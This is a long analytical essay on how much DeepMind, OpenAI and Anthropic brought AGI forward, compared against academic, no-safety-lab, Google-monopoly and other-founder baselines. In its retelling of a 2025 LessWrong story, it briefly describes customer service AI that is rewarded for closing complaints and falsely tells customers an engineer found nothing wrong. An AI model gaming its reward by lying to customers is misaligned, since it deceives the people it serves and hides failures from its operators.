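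Cheaper chips would not take a poorly funded field all the way to AGI quickly either. If the computing that a fixed budget buys doubles every two and a half years, a thousandfold increase takes 25 years. Falling chip prices are a much stronger reason to think the field would not have stayed poorly funded. Once a university group could train a striking language model on a grant, some company would probably have offered to pay for a bigger one, as Google did with Hinton after AlexNet. It is therefore reasonable to stipulate a mostly academic field as the baseline, even though the field would probably not have stayed that way for more than a decade or so.

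### When this baseline fits the question

The academic baseline is legitimate for judging industrial AI as a whole, such as whether the move from universities to companies left the world less time to prepare for AGI, or whether governments should have limited how much computing companies could use. These questions are about corporate investment, so it is right to remove it. Fogel likewise removed every railroad at once, so his result does not measure the effect of a single railroad company.

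For OpenAI, the mostly academic baseline breaks the rule that everything before the divergence date stays as it was. When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, Google Brain was four years old, Google owned DeepMind, and Facebook and Baidu had large research groups. Removing OpenAI would not change any of this. The baseline fits Anthropic even less well, because GPT-3 already existed when Anthropic was founded in 2021.

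DeepMind is a less clear case because it was founded in 2010, before Google Brain. Without DeepMind, companies might have lost interest in neural networks and the field might have drifted back to the universities, but this outcome should have a low probability. Google and Baidu both started working on neural networks while DeepMind was a small startup with no product, and they were soon using the technology to improve products they already sold.

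## Compared with a world without safety-motivated labs

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka said he would feel better about a world in which none of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic existed. The matching baseline removes all three labs but leaves Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu free to spend as they like. Large language models would probably have arrived several years later in that world. It is much less certain that AGI would also have come several years later, because late starters can use the cheaper chips available by then.

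### What remains

This baseline removes each lab at its founding, in 2010, 2015 and 2021, and the founders carry on with whatever they were doing. Sutskever, for example, stays at Google, which had bought the startup he formed with Hinton and Krizhevsky. A commenter on the Lightcone announcement named him, along with Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Hassabis, as someone who would have worked on AI even without LessWrong.

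This baseline also needs a rule about whether new safety-motivated labs can replace the ones removed. Without DeepMind, Musk would have had less reason to fear Google, but he might still have paid for a lab out of a general worry about AI. If the baseline allows that, the comparison mostly measures how soon he would have found people to run it. A clearer baseline removes all safety-motivated labs, so that nobody starts an AI company mainly because they fear AGI, though people can still start one for money or out of ambition.

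The remaining companies would still have considerable expertise in language models. Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind the GPT models. Before GPT-3, Nvidia had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft had trained one with 17 billion, both larger than GPT-2. But both came after GPT-2, and Nvidia's followed GPT-2's design, so we can't assume that either company would have trained such a model as early without OpenAI.

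The labs' effects on each other also disappear. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, but this baseline includes neither OpenAI nor DeepMind. Similarly, someone guessed that Anthropic had brought AGI forward by three to five months, mainly because they thought it had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. That guess assumes OpenAI exists. Adding up separate estimates for the three labs therefore doesn't give the effect of removing them all.

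### How the labs could have brought AGI forward

The argument that safety-motivated labs sped up AGI has several steps. A commenter on the Lightcone announcement set out a version of it while trying to reconstruct Habryka's view.

The labs first made AGI respectable to spend money on. In the early 2010s, many researchers avoided the term because disappointed funders had withdrawn from the field during several "AI winters". A request to build an expensive model with no product in mind could look foolish elsewhere but was reasonable at a lab whose stated purpose was AGI.

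OpenAI then showed that scaling up language models improves them. GPT-1 got barely any attention. Many sceptics inside the company changed their minds after GPT-2, because training it to predict the next word more accurately had also made it better at tasks that seemed only loosely related. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers, including most of Anthropic's seven future founders, published scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing used. These laws made huge training runs less risky, because a company could estimate in advance how much better a bigger model would perform. GPT-3 followed within months, with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type, and OpenAI published a paper about that too.

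ChatGPT then drew money into AI. *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, describes how companies moved resources to compete with ChatGPT. Microsoft laid off 10,000 workers around the time it invested $10 billion in OpenAI. At Baidu, researchers using AI to look for drugs had to suspend their work and give their chips to the team building a chatbot. By January 2025, the six largest technology companies had gained $8 trillion in market value since ChatGPT's release.

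The final step is from money to AGI. More money pays for more researchers and larger training runs, and it gives chipmakers a reason to design their products for AI. This step is the hardest to check, and people who argue that AGI would have come much later without these labs often say little about it.

### Why the delay might be long

The best evidence for a long delay is how little other companies did after GPT-3. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020, so everyone could see what a large language model could do. Researchers at Facebook asked their managers for the resources to build something similar, were turned down, and had to find what computing power they could on their own. LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's approach and expected it to reach its limits quickly. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their existing research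 without suspending other projects. Google also held back until ChatGPT came out.

In August 2020, 86 days after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, an observer noted that nobody had since announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's, let alone GPT-3. Three months is a short time to plan and train such a model, so this alone proves little. But the big companies' hesitation lasted more than two years. If GPT-3 didn't persuade their managers to spend heavily, it's hard to believe they would have paid to build the first such model around the time OpenAI did.

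China is especially unlikely to have gone first. A Chinese researcher remarked that no team there would have got $1 billion without explaining what the technology was for. Consistent with this, Chinese companies and investors began to fund enormous models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT, when they had evidence that they could earn the money back.

OpenAI had an unusual combination of rich founders, belief in AGI and an exceptional fundraiser in Altman. It was also willing to train on huge amounts of text scraped from websites and pirated books, which an established company with more to lose might have avoided. Even OpenAI might not have secured Microsoft's investment, which came only after GPT-2 had partly won over Bill Gates.

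Hao goes further, arguing that "nothing about this form of AI" was inevitable. Hao attributes the dominance of large language models to thousands of subjective choices by people with the power to make them. Hao also thinks much of what society needs from AI calls for smaller models and a variety of methods.

This is a strong argument about chatbots, but it doesn't establish when AGI would have arrived. Hao regards AGI as largely a rhetorical device that helps OpenAI pursue wealth and power, and the argument is about which kind of AI we got. Applying it to AGI dates requires assuming that large language models are the fastest route to AGI, or at least that no other route would have been nearly as fast.

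Some of Hao's evidence suggests that the labs also slowed some progress toward AGI. The race to build bigger models has reduced the number of independent researchers and left companies with less money for exploratory work. If AGI needs an idea that one of those researchers would have had, the labs may have delayed that part of the work. I know of no good way to quantify this effect, but it should make the estimated acceleration somewhat smaller.

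People who have tried to quantify the delay have mostly estimated when something like ChatGPT would have appeared. One critic of the safety community's role guessed that it would have come at least a few years later without OpenAI. Another writer guessed three to seven years later, reasoning that few organisations could have made OpenAI's bets on scale and RLHF, and fewer would have chosen to. These estimates are careful people's impressions, not calculations. They also cover only the removal of OpenAI, so the delay from removing all three labs could be longer.

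In an online debate around the end of 2023, one participant gave a much longer estimate. They thought that if the three labs shut down then, ordinary businesses might work towards AGI without a clear direction for a few more decades. They compared the labs to the Manhattan Project, which needed talent, money and leaders with a vision in the same place. Opponents replied that many other people, including investors, now believed in AGI. They pointed to EleutherAI, a group of enthusiasts outside the main labs who had copied the labs' models and founded their own organisation. ChatGPT was widely known by 2023, so the opponents' reply is much stronger for that date than for 2015.

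### Why a late start might cost little

A company that refused to pay for a large model in 2020 faced 2020 prices. As chips get cheaper, trying the idea takes less money and less confidence that it will work, so someone eventually tries it.

When that happens, the field can move faster than the labs did, because it can use all the cheap computing power that has built up in the meantime (the hardware overhang). The commenter who reconstructed Habryka's argument believed that the labs had changed the start date of serious AGI research much more than the end date. The commenter expected latecomers to make shockingly fast progress once they got going.

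The commenter also said what would make this wrong: if a surprisingly large part of AI progress had come from conceptual insights that had to follow one another. A simple model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that AGI needs two things, enough affordable computing and a certain number of years of research that nobody can skip, because each step depends on the results of the one before. AGI then arrives at whichever of these dates is later:

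- the date when enough computing becomes affordable
- the date when serious research starts, plus the years of research that nobody can skip

Suppose also that enough computing becomes affordable in 2030 in both histories, and that serious research starts in 2015 with the labs and in 2025 without them. All these dates are invented.

| Research that nobody can skip | AGI with the labs | AGI without the labs | Acceleration |
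|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2030 | 2030 | 0 years |
| 9 years | 2030 | 2034 | 4 years |
| 15 years | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |

Research starts ten years late in every row, but the delay to AGI ranges from zero to the full ten years. If the research takes only five years, the labs finish it in 2020 and then have to wait for chips, so starting early gains them nothing. If it takes 15 years, cheap chips can't help those who start late, and AGI is delayed by the full ten years.

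This model assumes that computing becomes affordable on the same date in both histories, which favors the latecomers, because the labs' own demand helped pay for better chips. Nvidia wouldn't give Hinton a graphics card in 2009 and took years to make neural networks a priority. If the lack of AI customers delayed affordable computing until 2033, the acceleration in the top row would rise from zero to three years. The other two rows would stay the same, because the research in those rows takes longer than the chips take to become affordable.

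Cheaper chips are also a poor substitute for larger budgets. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as assumed earlier, a training run becomes 16 times cheaper after ten years. If GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and GPT-4 about $100 million, the labs gained more than that by spending 20 times as much. Latecomers would therefore still have to persuade someone to pay for much larger runs. They might do so quickly after a striking result, but chip factories take years to build, and a rush of orders would push prices up.

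### The estimates in the Lightcone thread

Several commenters on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* gave numerical estimates that differed widely, even though they shared a worry about AGI.

The range of 6 to 48 months comes from the commenter who couldn't tell how large an effect Habryka meant. The commenter's own estimate was under 48 months, even if the labs had gained a ten-year head start, which the commenter doubted. That estimate depends on hardware overhang. Starting ten years late would delay AGI by under four years only if the latecomers did the same work at least six years faster. If AGI arrives in 2030 and the race began with OpenAI in 2015, they would have to do 15 years' work in nine. If the race began with GPT-2 in 2019, they would have to do 11 years' work in under five, and it seems doubtful that cheaper chips would speed them up that much.

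Another commenter, who was "very angry" about what had happened, put the speedup at "around five years in expectation" without giving any reasoning. The figure could mean that, without these labs, others would have started five years later and made up none of the delay, or that they would have started ten years later and made up half of it. Anyone defending the figure has to choose between these versions, because evidence that latecomers catch up quickly would undermine the first and support the second.

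A member of the team that had revived LessWrong assumed people thought the speedup was 10 to 40 years, and was surprised that they thought it was only about five. Someone replied that a longer speedup would require some reason for hardware progress to stop, because otherwise what the labs were doing in 2023 would become cheap enough within a decade for somebody else to try. This argument limits how late others would start, but it limits the delay to AGI only if they then progress at least as fast as the labs did.

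One person in the thread gave about a 3% chance that people close to the rationality community had sped up AGI by more than a decade. This low estimate fits better with the view that a decade is a long time for chips to keep getting cheaper without anyone trying something similar. It doesn't reflect a belief that the labs were easy to replace, because the same person didn't think AGI arriving soon was particularly overdetermined (an outcome is overdetermined when it has so many sufficient causes that removing one would change little).

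Suppose there is a 97% chance that the speedup was at most four years and a 3% chance that it was more than ten. Even if every speedup in the first group were exactly four years, those in the second would have to average about 37 years for the expected speedup to be five. So a person who expects five years, and who thinks more than ten very unlikely, must give a substantial probability to speedups of between four and ten years. The disagreement with the first commenter is real, and it is about how well latecomers would catch up.

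The commenters were discussing the influence of the rationality and effective altruism communities, and of ideas about alignment, so none of these estimates is strictly about removing the three labs. DeepMind or OpenAI might have existed without that influence, in which case removing the labs would delay AGI by more than removing the communities.

### A story in which nobody was worried

A short story posted on LessWrong in 2025 describes a world without DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or any famous person warning about AI. In it, AlexNet still appears, but companies buy graphics chips and refit their data centres years later than they actually did. Transformers catch on because they are easy to run across many chips and easy to turn into products. In 2021, cloud companies begin to offer language models, which the engineers call parrots, as a dull technical service. These models are somewhat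 better than GPT-2.

In the story, scaling comes late because nobody is looking for general intelligence. Hobbyists are the first to train much larger models, using stolen data, and big companies quietly copy them. Around 2025, about three years later than in reality, the largest models are trained with as much compute as GPT-3.5. By 2027 companies are spending billions of dollars on models that run on much better chips than the labs had at the same stage. By 2028 AI progress in the story has mostly caught up with a well-known forecast of extremely capable AI in 2027.

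In a world without safety-motivated labs, safety work hardly exists. Companies don't pay to train models on human preferences, and they treat failures as ordinary engineering problems. For example, a telecoms company rewards its customer service software for closing complaints quickly, so the software tells customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong, and the company apologises and carries on. By the time people take the danger seriously, AI already runs much of the world's infrastructure.

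The story's author says that the story is not evidence, and offers it as a warning against assuming that a world without the labs would have had more time to solve problems that nobody had raised. The story shows that a late start followed by a sudden rush is a coherent possibility, but not that it is likely, since the author chose how quickly each event followed the last.

The speed of the catching up in the story depends heavily on two of those choices. In the story, a model as large as GPT-4 costs several million dollars in 2026 instead of $100 million or more. Using the rates assumed earlier, with chips and methods each halving the cost every two and a half years, a $100 million run would still cost about $11 million four years later. The story also requires an enormous supply of chips, which becomes available because ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking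 machines, licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others under pressure from European regulators. That licensing is a second change to history, and it doesn't obviously follow from the absence of three AI labs. Without it, the catching up would probably take longer.

One reader replied that the difference would have been much smaller. The reader guessed that without Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or anyone who directly replaced them, AI progress would have been perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, Deep Blue had publicly beaten the world chess champion, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had predicted when computers would match the human brain. People would still have wanted computers that could play Go or hold a conversation. The reader thought Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and investors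 sped up a process already under way, and that others would have made similar connections a little later.

The author answered that people who argue this way treat technology's course as fixed in advance, and questioned whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their aims, would have concentrated on language models. The author added that solar power lost decades when the excitement and the market for it faded. Solar power is a useful example of a late start, but it is an imperfect guide to how late AGI would arrive, because computer chips had millions of other buyers, including gamers, and would have kept improving while AI companies ignored large models.

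The reader's estimate of six to twelve months isn't directly comparable to the estimate of three to seven years for a chatbot without OpenAI. The reader removed two thinkers and their ideas, but expected other people to have founded ambitious AI companies anyway. Removing the companies changes the industry more, even though it leaves more of the ideas in place.

### Telling a lost start from a lost end date

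The history of AlexNet supports both sides. Many companies could have afforded to build something like it earlier, but nobody did until the necessary hardware cost roughly $1,000. Almost the whole field of computer vision then followed. So a good idea can go unused for a long time until someone believes in it, and others can then catch up very fast. But recognising objects in photographs is a much narrower task than AGI, and AlexNet's history doesn't show how many years of research AGI requires.

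Researchers could get closer to an answer by training models with 2019 methods on today's chips. If those models came close to the best current ones, most of the progress since then would be due to computing power, and latecomers could have caught up quickly. If they fell far short, new methods mattered a lot, and the speed of catching up would depend on whether researchers could have found those methods in parallel. Ten teams can test ten independent ideas in a year, but extra teams help much less if each idea depends on the one before.

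The speed at which real latecomers catch up is also evidence about the length of the delay. EleutherAI could copy OpenAI's work because OpenAI had published so much of it, but a latecomer in the baseline would not have those publications. GPT-4 is a better test because OpenAI kept its technical details secret. Competitors knew that such a model was possible but had to work out much of the method themselves. If they needed only a year or two, that would favour a short delay, though it would be much weaker evidence if they managed it mainly by hiring people from the three labs, who would never have learned how to do it in the baseline.

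Chipmakers' plans could show whether the overhang would have existed without the labs. If Nvidia had already planned faster chips with more memory before it expected large orders from AI companies, latecomers would still have had most of the cheap computing. If it designed those chips because of the orders, removing the labs would have delayed the hardware as well as the research. The relevant plans predate GPT-2's release in 2019, and judging DeepMind's influence would require even earlier ones.

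## Compared with a Google monopoly

OpenAI's founders had their own baseline, a future in which Google reached AGI with no serious rival. AGI would probably have come later in that future if the monopoly had lasted. But the founders' stated aim was to keep one company from controlling AGI, and in their 2015 emails they hardly discussed whether a second lab would bring it sooner.

### What the founders wrote and what they told the court

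On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and concluded that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the field's 50 best researchers. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

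Altman's argument covers whether people will build AGI and who will build it first, but not when. Someone can agree that AGI was coming anyway and still think a second well-funded lab brought it years closer.

The founders also expected Google to be fast. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever replied that the field still lacked key ideas. Three days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Sutskever and Greg Brockman described Musk as worried that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". If Google had been that close, OpenAI could hardly have brought AGI forward. For anyone who borrows the founders' baseline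 today, the right choice is the slower Google that actually existed, because the founders' fears don't change what Google would have done.

Musk sued Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He testified that he once asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports his account that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he also said Google then had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that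 Musk really cared about winning the race with Google. Altman testified that the founders didn't want AGI "under the control of any one person".

Musk's story about Page is his own account of a private conversation, and his case depended on OpenAI having had a charitable purpose. The emails are better evidence because Altman and Musk wrote them before their legal dispute arose. Still, both sides in court treated OpenAI as having been founded to counter Google.

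The verdict in Musk's lawsuit adds nothing to this history, because neither the jury nor the judge ruled on why the founders started OpenAI or what Google would have done without it. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had filed his claims too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk has said he will appeal.

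### DeepMind stays in the picture

The Google monopoly baseline removes OpenAI and the companies that grew out of it, chiefly Anthropic. It probably also removes xAI, which Musk launched in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI. It still includes a safety-motivated lab, DeepMind, which Google had owned for almost two years when OpenAI started.

Comparing actual history with a Google monopoly leaves out any acceleration caused by DeepMind, because DeepMind's work is in both histories. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2030, that it would have arrived in 2032 without OpenAI, and that it would have arrived in 2034 without either OpenAI or DeepMind. The comparison gives an acceleration of two years, so a critic who reports that figure as the effect of "the safety-motivated labs" counts only half of the four years that the two labs together contributed.

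Google would also have kept people it actually lost. Sutskever worked there until OpenAI recruited him, and Dario Amodei was at Google Brain when OpenAI opened. In the baseline, the company with the most computing power still employs two of the people who later did the most to promote large language models. Google might not have listened to them, but its actual record reflects their departure, so it probably somewhat understates how fast Google would have moved.

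### Why a dominant company might wait

A company with a profitable product has a reason to be slow in replacing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a monopolist earns a profit of *P* before an invention and *P′* afterwards. The invention is worth only *P′* − *P* to the monopolist, because it gives up the old profit. A newcomer has no old profit to give up, so it gains all of *P′* if the invention is a big enough improvement. Arrow showed that the newcomer also gains more than the monopolist from smaller improvements, though less than *P′*.

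As an invented example, suppose that search earns Google $100 billion a year and that a chatbot would replace it completely.

| Chatbot's yearly profit | Newcomer's gain | Google's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $120 billion | $20 billion | 6 |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion | 2 |
| $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $900 billion | 1.1 |

If developing and running the chatbot cost another $30 billion a year, only a newcomer would go ahead in the top row, while both Google and a newcomer would in the bottom row. Arrow proved that the ratio always shrinks as the invention gets more valuable, though it never falls to 1.

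AGI would be worth far more than search, so it belongs near the bottom of the table. Arrow's argument therefore implies that a Google monopoly would have delayed chatbots much more than it would have discouraged Google from pursuing AGI. The delay to chatbots could still have delayed AGI, but only by postponing the investment that followed ChatGPT.

The argument has limits even for chatbots. Arrow analysed inventions that make an existing product cheaper. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that the result can reverse for new products. It compares a monopolist that sells both the old product and the new one with a newcomer that must compete against the old one. In its model, the monopolist has more to gain than the newcomer whenever the new product is better than the old one.

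Arrow also defined a monopoly as a market that nobody else can enter, and Google's position in AI was never that secure. If a rival can take the search business, Google doesn't protect its profits by waiting. The central point of *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro 2012) is that companies innovate when doing so lets them win profitable sales or keep the ones they have.

Under a lasting Google monopoly, neither Google nor OpenAI would have had the competitive scare that led each to declare a "code red." Fortune (2026) attributes Google's to fear for its search business, which ChatGPT had suddenly put at risk. The same article describes the reverse in late 2025, when OpenAI declared its own after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals.

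### Why it might invest anyway

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with some market power have more reason and more means to do research than small ones. Arrow partly agreed, arguing that research is risky and nobody will insure it, but a corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue, can absorb the failures itself.

Google funded DeepMind for years without needing a product in return, whereas OpenAI had to raise outside money and got it from Microsoft by showing results. A Google without rivals could have kept funding research towards AGI for a long time, so the monopoly baseline is very different from one in which companies lose interest.

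Schumpeter's point about financial means has weakened, as Shapiro notes, because small companies can now raise venture capital. Arrow also thought it important to try a wide variety of approaches at the start of a line of research, when nobody knows which will succeed. That is a reason to doubt that one rich company is enough. OpenAI tried one such approach, training ever larger language models, before Google did, even though Google had the money, the chips and the transformer.

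### What Google did before ChatGPT

Google announced the chatbots Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, but released neither to the general public before ChatGPT came out. In remarks from December 2025, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, the Google co-founder explained that the company was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". He also admitted that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after it published the transformer paper, and called OpenAI's decision to pursue the idea "a super smart insight".

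The two kinds of restraint Brin was describing affect AGI progress differently. Underinvestment slows research directly. Keeping a chatbot private still lets researchers improve it, but deprives investors and competitors of the demonstration that ChatGPT later gave them.

Google also divided its AI effort. Before ChatGPT's release, Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, tried and failed to get it to concentrate on one large model. Google Brain and DeepMind stayed separate until April 2023, when chief executive Sundar Pichai merged them and wrote that this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", according to Fortune (2023). Chief executives often make such claims about reorganisations, but if Pichai was even partly right, Google could have sped up years earlier and did so only under pressure from a rival.

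Pichai expected the merger to bring progress by putting talent and computing power together, and a monopoly would have had even more of both in one place. This complicates the belief that competition always speeds things up. But a company without rivals may never notice that it needs to use its talent and computing power better. An unnamed engineer told Fortune in 2026 that when something at Google is "significantly underperforming", the usual answer is a huge reorganisation. Without OpenAI's models to compare with its own, Google would have had trouble telling that it was underperforming.

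Google did, however, announce PaLM in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. PaLM was a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. This is decent evidence that Google would have built large models on its own, but weaker evidence of when, because PaLM came almost two years after GPT-3 had shown how much scale could improve a language model.

A rough calculation shows how the lack of competition could matter even after Google got started. Suppose AGI arrives seven years after ChatGPT, and the money ChatGPT attracts makes progress 50% faster. Those seven years then bring as much progress as 10.5 years at the old pace. Suppose instead that Google, left alone, releases its chatbot three years later.

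- If the pace then rises by half, as it did in actual history, the remaining 7.5 years' worth of progress takes 5 years. AGI comes 1 year late.
- If the pace rises by only a quarter, because Google has nobody to outspend, the remaining progress takes 6 years. AGI comes 2 years late.

The chatbot is equally late in both cases. People who argue about the monopoly baseline mostly discuss how long Google would have kept its chatbots private, but how hard it would have worked after releasing them can matter just as much.

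### Would the monopoly have lasted?

Google was the strongest company in the field, but it was far from the only one hiring, so Musk's claim that it had all the money and talent doesn't fit the emails very well. When he chose a funding figure for OpenAI's launch in November 2015, he worried about sounding hopeless next to what "Google or Facebook are spending". In February 2016, Brockman listed the pay OpenAI was competing with. Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million, while DeepMind had offered a third $250,000. Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash.

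Microsoft also wanted to develop deep learning on its cloud service, and in September 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Musk testified that OpenAI depended on his connection to Microsoft's chief executive, so another startup might not have got the same terms. Even without OpenAI, though, Microsoft would have had a cloud business to promote.

Google's researchers were another source of challengers. Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer's inventors, co-founded the language model company Cohere in 2019. Noam Shazeer, another of the inventors, and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbots at Google and left in 2021 to start Character.AI after Google wouldn't release their work. GPT-2 was already out by then, and OpenAI's example probably made investors more willing to listen. But Shazeer and De Freitas would have been frustrated with Google in the baseline too.

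A slow Google monopoly would be hard to sustain. If Google keeps good chatbots private, its researchers have a reason to leave and its competitors have an opening. If it moves fast enough to discourage everyone else, AGI isn't much delayed. A slow monopoly would survive only if Microsoft, Meta and investors were all slow too. That is conceivable, since Facebook's managers turned down a request to build something like GPT-3 even after seeing it.

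The longer AGI takes, though, the less likely the monopoly is to last. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a serious challenger appears. The monopoly then has a 48% chance of surviving from December 2015 to ChatGPT's actual release date seven years later, and a 21% chance of surviving for 15 years. Someone who expects it to last until AGI must assume either a much lower yearly chance of a challenger or that AGI arrives very early.

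### Models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper, models how the number of companies affects a race for AGI. In the model, each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing more in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI and reduces the company's chance of being first.

In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. With invented numbers, one company with 100 chips might use 40 for speed, while two companies with 50 chips each might use 30 each, for a total of 60. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company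 whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

This supports the view that a Google monopoly would have been slower, but the model assumes that companies see enormous value in reaching AGI first and take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Those assumptions fit the leading labs in 2026 fairly well, but not Google's managers in 2018, who by Brin's account weren't taking the transformer very seriously. The comparison also holds the industry's total resources fixed, whereas OpenAI drew a lot of new money into AI. Removing OpenAI would therefore shrink the total as well as concentrate it, and the delay would probably be longer than in the model.

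*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the progression from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three competing labs, each accepts another month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, partly because a lab that waits may lose the prize to a rival. Setting the number of labs to one in Gan's formula lowers this threshold to 0.25 points, the same as under a rule that binds every lab. The progression takes 18 months with three racing labs, but 69 months if they are bound by the common rule or if a monopolist has only one lab's computing power.

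If that is even roughly right, rivals have their largest effect near the end, and an estimate based only on delayed chatbots misses it. But Gan's figures are illustrative. They assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and a monopolist that believes in the danger and acts on it. Google might slow down if Hassabis ran it, but not if it were run by Page as Musk described him in testimony. In a January 2026 interview, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). A monopoly meets that condition automatically, though Hassabis would still need the consent of Google's management.

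Fudenberg and Koh also prove that two rivals never stop developing earlier than a monopolist would. In their model each company advances at the same constant speed until it stops, so the result is about how far companies develop a dangerous technology. It can't show that a monopolist would take longer to reach a given level of the technology.

### Speed and power

The evidence suggests that a Google monopoly would have delayed AGI. Google held back its chatbots, left its teams divided and sped up when a rival threatened it. Models of racing also imply a delay. The delay could easily have been a year or two if the monopoly had lasted, but much less if Microsoft or a startup had soon ended it.

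OpenAI's founders were worried about Google's power over AI, and delaying AGI doesn't address that worry. OpenAI's success in breaking Google's lead also doesn't rebut the charge that it brought AGI closer, which Musk now seems to accept. In July 2026 he told The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's grip on AI, and that the result, including Anthropic's later split from OpenAI, had been a faster race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Backing OpenAI was a failure only if he meant to slow AI down, because it did give Google competitors.

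OpenAI's founding may not have spread control of AGI very widely. Altman's plan of June 2015 gave the technology to a foundation that would use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He proposed Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself.

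## Compared with the same labs under other founders

In the fourth baseline, labs much like DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still exist, but their founders have no particular fear of AGI. People rely on this baseline, often without naming it, when they defend a lab by saying that someone else would have done the same work.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post for people who worry about AGI, rejects the usual defence that advancing AI does little harm if others are likely to do similar work soon afterwards. It argues that anyone who thinks AGI could well be catastrophic should want much stronger evidence before speeding it up.

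### What follows if the place is sure to be filled

If another lab is certain to do the same work at the same time, AGI arrives on the same date and the acceleration is about zero. That result is built into the baseline, so anyone who reports it as a finding about OpenAI has assumed the answer to the question in dispute.

A fairer calculation averages over the possible outcomes, as before. Suppose that without OpenAI, there is a 90% chance that another lab takes its place and AGI arrives 1 month later, and a 10% chance that nobody does and AGI arrives 24 months later. The expected acceleration from OpenAI is then 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.3 months. Someone who rounds 90% up to certainty gets 1 month, which underestimates the effect by more than two thirds.

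A lab also causes some acceleration if other founders would have done the same work later. In early 2023, a critic argued that RLHF research must have had no net effect if others would have done it anyway. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most of the effects anyone has in science and engineering come from making things happen sooner.

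It can still be useful to assume that other founders would have started the same labs on the same dates, because the comparison then isolates how the founders behaved. This is the right baseline for asking whether founders without any fear of AGI would have held back the full version of GPT-2 or built a safety team before they had a product.

Founders' conduct can also affect speed, so the acceleration may not be exactly zero even against this baseline. Founders who cared only about profit might have released GPT-2 at once, in which case the actual founders' caution slowed progress a little. But they might also have refused to use 10,000 GPUs for one language model, or kept the scaling laws secret. According to *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, publishing those laws did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible.

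The difference in conduct may also be smaller than the founders hoped. Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued in 2023 that a careful lab needs investors and staff, who are hard to attract if it loudly calls for AI development to slow down. He therefore expected such a lab to oppose any regulation that would substantially slow its own research. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought this far from obvious, since large companies in other industries have often supported rules that slow everyone down.

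### Labs that started for other reasons

The founders of several AI companies did not give the danger of AI as a main reason for starting them. If such companies regularly did the important work before the safety-motivated labs, or only slightly after them, it would be reasonable to expect that other founders would have taken the place of the safety-motivated ones.

| Lab | Start | OpenAI's latest model or product at the time | What the lab then did |
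|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 2017 | No language model yet | Released a model slightly larger than GPT-3 in August 2021, over a year after GPT-3 |
| Cohere | 2019 | GPT-2 | Opened its language models to customers in 2021, after OpenAI had done so with GPT-3 |
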